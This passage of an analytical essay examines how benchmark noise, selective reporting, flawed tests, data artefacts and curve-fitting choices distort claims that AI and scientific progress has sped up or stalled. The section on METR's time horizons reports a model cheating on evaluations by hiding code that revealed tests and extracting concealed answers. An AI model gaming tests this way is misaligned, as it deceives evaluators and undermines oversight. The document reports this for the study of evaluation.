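The comparison slightly favoured the simple methods, because they were newly tuned while the neural networks kept their published settings. But the original researchers had reported those settings as the best for the same data. Many of the margins were also small, such as 82.3% against 80.7%, so the study is better evidence that the neural methods were no improvement than that they were worse. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found in a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible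 neural ones. They concluded that common research practices had apparently led the field to "a certain level of stagnation", even though nearly every paper in those years reported progress.

### Chance and selection in language model scores

Research on language models has the same problems with baselines, and its results also depend more on luck. A language model usually generates words partly at random, so its score varies between runs of the same test. A popular test of mathematical reasoning uses the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American contest for school students, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

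In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the smallest tests. With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model will differ by at least 7 points about a third of the time, so someone who ran two equally good models once each could report the difference as progress. Running the same model on different computers changed its average score by up to 8 points.

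They then retested published models under equal conditions, running each one ten times on the AIME. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got 28.7% of the 2024 questions right. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train three new versions of it, called Open-RS, and reported gains of 10–15%. On retesting, these versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, no significant improvement. Most other models trained from DeepSeek's in this way did no better. The exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%.

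DeepScaleR kept its advantage on the new questions from the 2025 contest, with 30.3% against 22.3%. Reinforcement learning had raised another model, LIMR, from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, LIMR scored 7.8%, slightly below the 8.7% of the model it started from. Its makers had probably fitted it too closely to the older tests. The gains carried over much better for models trained to imitate worked solutions from larger models. One of them, s1.1, gained about 7 points on the 2024 questions and 14 on the 2025 ones.

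The retests show that many papers in early 2025 reported progress from reinforcement learning that other researchers could not reproduce, while the gains from imitating larger models were real. The models tested were small and openly available, so the results are not evidence against the leading companies' progress.

Developers can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and ranks models by the users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

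Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest rating. If chance moves each rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. If the company tests 27 versions before every release, each reported rating will be too high by roughly the same amount, so its rate of improvement will still look about right. If it tested one version last year and 27 this year, the extra 20 points will look like progress.

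Companies also received data from the Arena, which they could use to train models for it. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with the same kind of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model had learned to do well on questions like the Arena's, which may or may not make it more useful elsewhere. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and believed it had been at a disadvantage, as the paper discloses. Their interest is a reason to look for the Arena's side, but it does not affect the arithmetic of picking the best of 27.

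### Questions with no right answer

Faulty tests can also hide progress. If a share *b* of a benchmark's questions is broken, so that even a correct answer fails, then

reported score = (1 − *b*) × true success rate

With 10% of the questions broken, the scores look like this:

| True success | Reported score | True errors | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 20% | 28% |
| 90% | 81% | 10% | 19% |
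| 95% | 85.5% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

When true success rises from 90% to 95%, the reported score rises from 81% to 85.5%. The gain shrinks only from 5 points to 4.5, but the distortion is much greater on the scales that work best for strong systems. The true error rate halves, while the reported error rate falls by less than a quarter. On the logistic curve from the previous section, the gain shrinks from 0.75 units to 0.32. Once the system answers every valid question correctly, its reported score stays at 90% however much it improves.

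A plateau of this sort led OpenAI to audit SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix has to pass them all. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

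That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. On the valid problems, the best result would have risen from 90% to 97% in six months, so errors would have fallen by more than two thirds, compared with only a quarter in the published scores.

This correction goes too far, because models did solve some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, along with the correct version of the software that introduced it. Researchers call this contamination, meaning that the training data included the test's questions or answers. When OpenAI gave hints to models from three companies, all of them reproduced parts of the original problems or fixes.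 Flawed tests lowered the scores and contamination raised them, both by unknown amounts. The plateau was therefore poor evidence that AI had stopped improving at programming, but removing the flawed problems doesn't prove that it kept improving.

OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after another audit, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If models had failed all the broken tasks, no score could have exceeded about 70%. Some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass, but the reviewers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of the tests. Models must therefore also have passed some of the unfair tests, by guessing the hidden requirement or remembering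 it. The 57-point rise is far too large for these faults to explain all of it, but they make its exact size unreliable.

Mathematics benchmarks have errors too, even when experts write the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the set. According to a second-hand summary, backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly unchanged. Comparing a model's April score with a newer model's July score therefore counts the repairs as progress, unless the older model is run again on the corrected problems.

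### Whether science has become less disruptive

Missing records can create the appearance of a decline that lasts for decades. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that scientific papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive, meaning that new work increasingly built on earlier work instead of replacing it. They used an index based on citations. For any paper, one counts the later works that cite only the paper (*a*), those that cite both the paper and something in its reference list (*b*), and those that cite only something in its reference list (*c*). Then

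index = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

If a discovery makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite the discovery alone and the index will be close to 1, but if they keep citing the earlier work alongside it, the index will be close to −1. A paper with *a* = 6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 2 scores 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average index for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

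Holst and colleagues disputed this in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). Databases sometimes lack a paper's reference list, especially if the paper is old. No later paper can then be counted as citing its references, so *b* and *c* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.02, and the share of papers without a reference list falls from 20% to 2%. The overall average will fall from 0.216 to 0.040, about 80%, although science has not changed. When Holst and colleagues removed papers without reference lists, most of the decline disappeared.

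Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains even without these records. They added that their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for missing references, still shows a statistically significant fall. But with millions of papers, even a tiny fall will be statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more. Park and colleagues argue that it is substantial. Some decline seems likely, but the original figure of more than 90% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

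Even an accurate index would measure progress only indirectly. If papers cite more references than they used to, later researchers have more chances to cite one of them, which increases *c* and moves the index towards zero. A field can also advance quickly by building on its earlier results, as chip-making did for decades.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes a result depends on how the data are scored, even when the data are complete. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

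| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons double every four months, this one decision changes the result by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader could have concluded from that estimate that OpenAI had stalled, or from the highest that it had made a large advance.

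Each way of scoring cheating has a weakness. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which nobody tested. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It will also make the model look better than it is if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

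METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is a sensible way to measure how much honest work a model will do, but it can produce a false decline if newer models cheat more. Suppose two models could each solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly, but the newer one cheats on 20 tasks, including 12 it could have solved. The older model scores 60 and the newer one 48, although they are equally capable. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so rewriting a prompt could change the measured time horizon.

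METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but the judgement isn't evidence about whether the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in reaching it. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

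### Six checks, in order

Doing the checks in this order saves work, because the first ones require only some reading and the last may require new experiments. Judging whether a field has slowed requires applying the same checks to earlier gains as well as recent ones. Otherwise, unchecked earlier gains will make the recent ones look small.

1. Find the best earlier result on the same test, including results from old and simple methods, and compare the new score with that. The baseline in the announcement may be much weaker.

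2. Compare the tuning and the computing budget. Ask how many settings the researchers tried for each method, how many versions they tested before choosing one, and how much computation each system used per question. If the new system used ten times as much, run the old one with the same budget, or describe the gain as the joint effect of a new method and more spending.

3. Look for overlap between the test and the training data. Find out when the questions and answers became public and whether the developer had access to them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. A model that does much better on questions published before its training than on equally hard ones published afterwards has probably seen some of the answers.

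4. Ask experts to examine individual questions, including some that the systems got right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but will miss most of those that are too lenient.

5. Recalculate the result under every reasonable scoring rule. If a gain appears under only one of them, report the range. Check too that the rule has stayed the same over the years, and whether the behaviour it penalises has become more common.

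6. Repeat the comparison on new questions, written after the developers had finished both systems, with at least ten runs of each system if the test is small. A gain that holds on the new questions is probably real. If it disappears, check that the new questions are hard enough to separate the two systems before concluding that there was no progress.

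## Testing whether the rate has changed

Even when the scores are sound, two or three noisy readings can bend a line drawn by eye in either direction. To test for a change properly, an analyst chooses the measure, the systems to include and the starting date before looking at the results. The analyst then fits a straight line on the chosen scale, which represents a constant rate, along with some alternatives that bend or break, and tests how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. If a bent or broken line predicts better, the analyst removes points one at a time to see whether the result depends on a few of them.

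Leaving some scores out of the fit is necessary because a flexible curve can fit past scores well without describing the trend correctly. A straight line is a broken line whose two halves have the same slope, so the best broken line never fits worse than the best straight one. The extra freedom lets the broken line follow chance variation as well as real changes, and that variation won't recur in the scores left out.

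### How Epoch AI looked for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied these steps to four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means a constant doubling time, and acceleration means the doubling time got shorter.

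Epoch AI then had to decide which models to include. Analysts usually keep only those that set a record, but progress can then appear to speed up if companies start releasing models more often. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways: keeping the record-setters, keeping the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using the best score available on each day, and drawing straight lines between records. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

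Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. The first was a straight line. The second, the "reasoning split", used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The third was a line that could break once, but only if the break improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The other five were smooth curves that get steeper with time, ranging from one that steepens very slightly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

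Epoch AI constrained those five so that they could bend upwards but not downwards. That suits a study of whether progress has accelerated, but it limits what the study can show about stagnation. Only the split and the broken line could show a slowdown, and each allows only one change. If progress sped up in 2024 and slowed in late 2025, neither could represent both events. Anyone testing for a stall with the same method should add a curve that can flatten or a line with two breaks.

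To test predictions on the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones, then repeated this as it added each new score to the data. It ranked the curves by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, a period it had chosen in advance. It then repeated the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time for the daily series. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best. Epoch AI describes this technique as approximate rather than a formal statistical test.

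The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves also did well, so the evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular new rate.

On WeirdML V2, a straight line fit the scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. But the scores covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest, so they are poor evidence about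 work that is harder to check.

Holding back scores also can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves. Nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have proposed a split at reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September. The split describes what happened well, but its small errors make it look like a better forecast than anyone could have made at the time.

Mistaking a one-time jump for a steeper slope can make later progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a field gains 10 points every year, plus a single gain of 8 points from a new technique. It gains 28 points over the two years that include the new technique, or 14 a year, and 20 points over the next two, or 10 a year. Someone who compares the two periods will report a slowdown of almost 30%, even though the underlying rate stayed at 10 points a year.

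Dating the change is harder than detecting it. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI's pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. It warns that ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the 8 is less reliable than the 15. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning models, so either something besides reasoning models contributed to the acceleration or the estimated date is a few months off. The ECI has too few data points to show which.

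### The trouble with short windows

Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen in a roughly straight line at 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The pace over shorter periods varies enormously.

| Period | Best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August to 7 October 2025 | 150.0 to 150.5 | 3 |
| 7 October to 18 November 2025 | 150.5 to 153.4 | 25 |
| 18 November 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 153.4 to 161.3 | 18 |
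| Whole period | 150.0 to 161.3 | 16 |

In October 2025 an observer could have reported that progress had slowed to about a fifth of its usual pace, and six weeks later that it was running at nearly twice its usual pace. The pace had swung in a similar way a year before. The index rose at 23 points a year from September to December 2024, at 7 points a year from then until the end of March 2025, and at 55 points a year over the next 16 days. The average over those seven months was about 18 points a year.

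These swings occur because errors in individual scores distort the estimated rate more over short periods. If a reading is 2 points too high, the estimated rate is wrong by 12 points a year over two months, but by only 1 point a year over two years. Errors of that size are normal for the index. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which set the record on 18 November, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. The central estimate given with that interval is 154.0 instead of the 153.4 in the table above, so a recalculation moved one score by more than the index had gained between August and October.

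### METR's doubling times

The time horizon series contains a longer lull. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 from March 2023, 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. At that pace, a doubling would have taken more than two years, so in the spring of 2024 these fourteen months of data would have supported a claim that exponential growth had ended. But OpenAI's o3, released eleven months after GPT-4o, reached about two hours, which means that the horizon had doubled every ten or eleven weeks between the two releases.

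Even this lull depends partly on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the earlier version of GPT-4 to 8.5 minutes for the later one, an increase of more than 50% in eight months.

The climb that followed may also look steeper than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, when growth seemed to speed up. Nguyen and Fithian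 do not dispute that the growth is exponential. The ECI, which uses other tasks, also sped up at around the same time, so the easier range can explain only part of the acceleration.

A lull near the beginning of a series makes the estimated trend depend heavily on the starting date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, estimated one doubling every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The update of January 2026 gave the following doubling times:

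| First models included | 170 older tasks | 228 newer tasks | Growth per year, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(METR had not rerun the three oldest models on the newer tasks, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

The 131-day estimate starts in 2023 and includes the flat months after GPT-4, while the 89-day estimate starts in 2024 and leaves most of them out. This accounts for much of the difference between them. Both figures are correct, but anyone who quotes 89 days as the underlying trend is measuring from near a low point. If progress later returns to its average since 2023, it will seem to have slowed.

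Changing the tasks had an effect of similar size. The newer set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, including a 55% increase for GPT-5. The estimated gap between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the other 26.

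In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its software, an unintended penalty on steep curves that had raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, exaggerating growth. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of progress at the rates in the last two rows of the table. The mistake therefore had little effect on a trend fitted over several years, but it could easily have misled someone comparing the last two models. A chart kept by Dror Poleg, with data to April 2026, shows METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, almost the same as before.

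The newest point on the chart is usually the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks that METR had kept private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public ones. When METR changed the model's results to successes on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. This happened because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks, so it could drop more steeply on long ones. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

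Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models were improving rapidly and that this improvement was becoming harder to measure. The finding of rapid improvement does not show whether the rate has changed, because improvement could be rapid whether the rate had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

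### Anthropic's faster year

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same month, did concern a change in the rate. Its main statistical result comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR thought the true figure could lie anywhere between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

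The result depends on the baseline, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the baseline rate was a quarter below normal, a rate 1.9 times the baseline is only 1.4 times normal.

The result also depends on which models are in the series. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single step up, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They are relevant, but adding them only at the recent end could by itself create an apparent acceleration. Suppose a company's internal models are always three months ahead of its public ones. If an analyst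 uses public models up to last year and internal ones since, one year will appear to contain fifteen months of progress. The comparison is fair only if the analyst dates models the same way throughout, for instance by when training finished.

This is consistent with the steadier trend in the public ECI, where the best score from any company rose at about 16 points a year between August 2025 and April 2026. One company can speed up while the frontier advances at its usual pace, especially if that company started behind.

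### S-shaped curves on the same data

An S-shaped curve describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(*a* × date + *b*)))

The fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, on 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth. Their curve also fitted the horizons better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

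That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5, and 160 minutes for one whose horizon is 140. The squared errors are 25 and 400, so the second counts sixteen times as much, even though the second prediction is off by only a seventh and the first by a factor of two. The S-curve therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats equal ratios as equal errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested none of the curves on unseen data.

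Later models have provided such a test, and the simple S-curve failed it within months. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. This one puts that point in mid-2025, when the best horizons were around 100 minutes, so it implies a ceiling near 200 minutes. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks in December 2025, though the uncertainty interval included 200. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the newer tasks, or 7 hours with the public tasks excluded.

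Their second proposal is harder to dismiss. It treats the time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the basic language model and one from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential while new ones keep starting, but levels off after the last one. In their fit, the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so in June 2026. The forecast agrees closely with METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens.

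METR's tasks stopped giving reliable measurements two months before the forecasts diverged, so the series both sides relied on can't show which forecast is right. On the ECI, the best score rose from 161.3 in April 2026 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, a rate of about 13 points a year. That doesn't look like a plateau, but most of those months came before the predicted flattening. A later version of the paper, presented at a leading machine learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

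S-curves have a general weakness as forecasts, which is that the early part says very little about the ceiling. The growth rate of such a curve falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has used up:

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − level / ceiling)

A technology on an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is still growing at 90% of its initial rate when it reaches 100, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 is growing at 99%. An analyst would have to know the growth rate to within a few per cent to tell them apart, but METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, about 20% either way. METR declines to fit S-curves for much the same reason, since small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

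Forecasts of ever faster growth have the same problem. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and an S-curve to the newer METR data. All four fitted about equally well. With steady growth, AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years in about July 2032, and with one of the accelerating curves, in December 2029. With the S-curve, the time horizon almost never reached even one month. Readers should therefore attribute any confident forecast of a date or a plateau to the choice of curve.

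### How long a lull has to last

A lull can last long enough to show that the rate has fallen and still be too short to show that the fall will last. The first question has an answer that anyone can work out. Suppose a score has been rising by 15 points a year, the rate halves to 7.5, and individual readings vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, about right for Gemini 3 Pro's interval. After *t* years, the score will on average be 7.5*t* points below the old trend. People often treat a gap of two standard deviations, here 4 points, as the least that deserves attention. The gap reaches 4 points when

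*t* = 4 / 7.5 = 0.53 years

which is a little over six months.

This assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. If the analyst estimated it from eight readings spread evenly over two years, its slope is uncertain by about 1.1 points a year, and projections from it become less certain the further ahead they go. Detecting the same halving then takes about nine months.

| New rate, after 15 points a year | Old trend known exactly | Old trend estimated from eight readings |
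|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete stop) | 3 months | 4 months |
| 7.5 (half) | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 (two thirds) | 10 months | 16 months |

An outsider can notice a complete stop within a few months, but a moderate slowdown takes more than a year to confirm, and by then the field may have changed again. The two-month pause after GPT-5, which coincided with the talk of failure, left the ECI only 2 points, or one standard deviation, below its trend of 15 points a year.

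These waiting times are averages, and checking more often makes false alarms more likely. Even if the trend hasn't changed, a single reading falls at least two standard deviations below it about 2% of the time. Someone who checks twelve independent readings in a year therefore has roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one that low. Waiting for a second reading to confirm the first is safer.

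Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Four months of data can reveal a near stop if the measurements are precise, but not a moderate slowdown if they are noisy. Naam also compares this growth with other people's extrapolations, and would need the same internal measure for an earlier period to show that AI's usefulness at OpenAI had slowed.

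METR's chart is too noisy to reveal most short lulls. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the chart's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, though the two models came out 15 months apart and the second was plainly better. The overlap slightly exaggerates the problem, because both models attempted many of the same tasks. An unlucky selection of tasks would have shifted both estimates in the same direction, so the difference between them is more certain than either one.

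The second question, whether a fall in the rate will last, requires other evidence. At a minimum, the lull should be longer than the field's earlier temporary ones. AI's time horizon barely increased for about fourteen months after GPT-4 and then grew faster than before, so a new lull shorter than that would not be unusual, even if a precise series confirmed it.

Other technologies have had much longer lulls. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) examined the performance of 14 technologies in four markets and found long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. Textbooks had taught that a technology follows a single S-curve, and that managers should prepare to abandon it when the curve flattens. Any chart of records will have some flat stretches, since a record stands until somebody beats it, but long ones are harder to explain that way.

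When a technology improves in steps, the flat period between jumps looks just like the approach to a ceiling. An S-curve will fit the data well and put the ceiling just above the current level, and the next jump will exceed it, as Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling fitted to the models of 2025. This pattern is equally awkward for optimists. Technologies have often recovered from long stalls, but you can't tell from the length of a stall when the next jump will come, or whether there will be one, because that depends on what is holding the technology back.

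## Telling a fundamental obstacle from an ordinary difficulty

More work, money, equipment or debugging will solve many of the difficulties that hold a technology back, but researchers can get past a fundamental obstacle only by giving up one of the commitments that define their approach.

Papert thought that any sensible discussion of robots' prospects had to recognise at least four kinds of barrier. Turing barriers, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, are absolute because they concern things no finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from the limits of our present knowledge, not from the machine. Economic barriers keep people from trying ideas that might need a hundred years of programmers' time or a memory of a billion bits. People barriers come from the shortage of talented people who have the right knowledge and want to do the work.

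A real Turing barrier may still be irrelevant. Papert gave the example that no computer can correctly determine, for every statement in the predicate calculus (a formal logic), whether it is provable. He pointed out that humans can't do this either. A program can still prove many theorems, so the barrier matters only to someone who wants to settle every case.

Economic barriers can disappear without any effort by the people they hold back. Papert's billion bits come to 125 megabytes, and an ordinary phone now has dozens of times as much working memory. But some barriers that look economic can't be removed with any amount of money. In his memo, Papert quotes an estimate of about 10¹²⁰ different paths through a complete game of chess. A computer that examined a billion billion paths a second would need 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. This obstacle is fundamental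 for a program that searches every path, but it is an ordinary difficulty for one that searches selectively, and chess programmers gradually overcame that difficulty.

Papert's own diagnosis rested on a theory of intelligence. He thought intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and the main barriers would be money and people. He accused Dreyfus of seeing a Turing barrier, and the more romantic cyberneticists, who hoped intelligence would emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines, of seeing only a theory barrier. People who disagree about what intelligence is will therefore blame different barriers for the same failure, and naming the barrier does not settle their disagreement.

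### Lagging parts and failing principles

One lagging component can hold back a whole technology. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, calls such a component a reverse salient, a military term for a stretch of the front line that has fallen behind. His example is the ship's compass. From the middle of the nineteenth century, shipbuilders began using iron hulls and electric motors, whose magnetic fields threw off the magnetic compass. As guns gained range, a wrong compass reading led to larger errors of aim. The inventor Elmer Sperry and several others concentrated on the compass, helped by research money from the arms race. By the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetic fields.

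A ship's own magnetism was close to a fundamental obstacle for the magnetic compass. Navigators could cancel it by placing small magnets and iron balls around the needle, but they had to adjust these for each ship, and again whenever its magnetism changed. For the ship as a whole it was an ordinary difficulty, because one part changed and the rest stayed the same.

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) explains why one obstacle can be both fundamental and ordinary. Arthur defines a technology as a means to a human purpose, built around a base principle, the idea of using some effect for that purpose. Each component is itself a technology with its own base principle, and a complicated machine can have five or six layers of them. Sperry replaced the base principle of the compass, but at the level of the ship he replaced a part. A claim that an obstacle is fundamental is therefore incomplete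 without the level at which it applies.

Arthur counts a technology as radically new only if it uses a new base principle to achieve its purpose. By this standard, James Watt improved the steam engine rather than inventing it, because his separate condenser was a new component for Thomas Newcomen's existing principle. Watt's improvement mattered more economically than many inventions do, so an approach can still have large gains ahead without changing its principle. Arthur admits that people can often dispute whether a principle is new.

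Some obstacles lie outside the technology. Early in the twentieth century, according to Hughes, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which supplied current at ten different frequencies. Electricity cost more than in Chicago, and people used less of it. The cause was a series of laws, passed from 1882 onwards, that kept electrical supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities. British physics and engineering were as good as those of other countries, so comparing only generators and motors would not have explained the difference. Parliament could have removed this barrier without any technical advance, and Papert's list has no obvious place for it.

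A reverse salient often starts as a vague nuisance that people interpret differently. TU Delft's *Systems Approach* (2010), a set of lecture slides, says that somebody has to restate it as a "critical problem", in terms that people can act on, before anyone can work on it, and that there may be several ways to restate it. On the iron ship, one could ask how to correct the magnetic needle or how to find north without magnetism. If years pass and nobody can restate a difficulty as a problem that a competent person could start on, the field has probably met a theory barrier, and more money will not help much until somebody has an idea.

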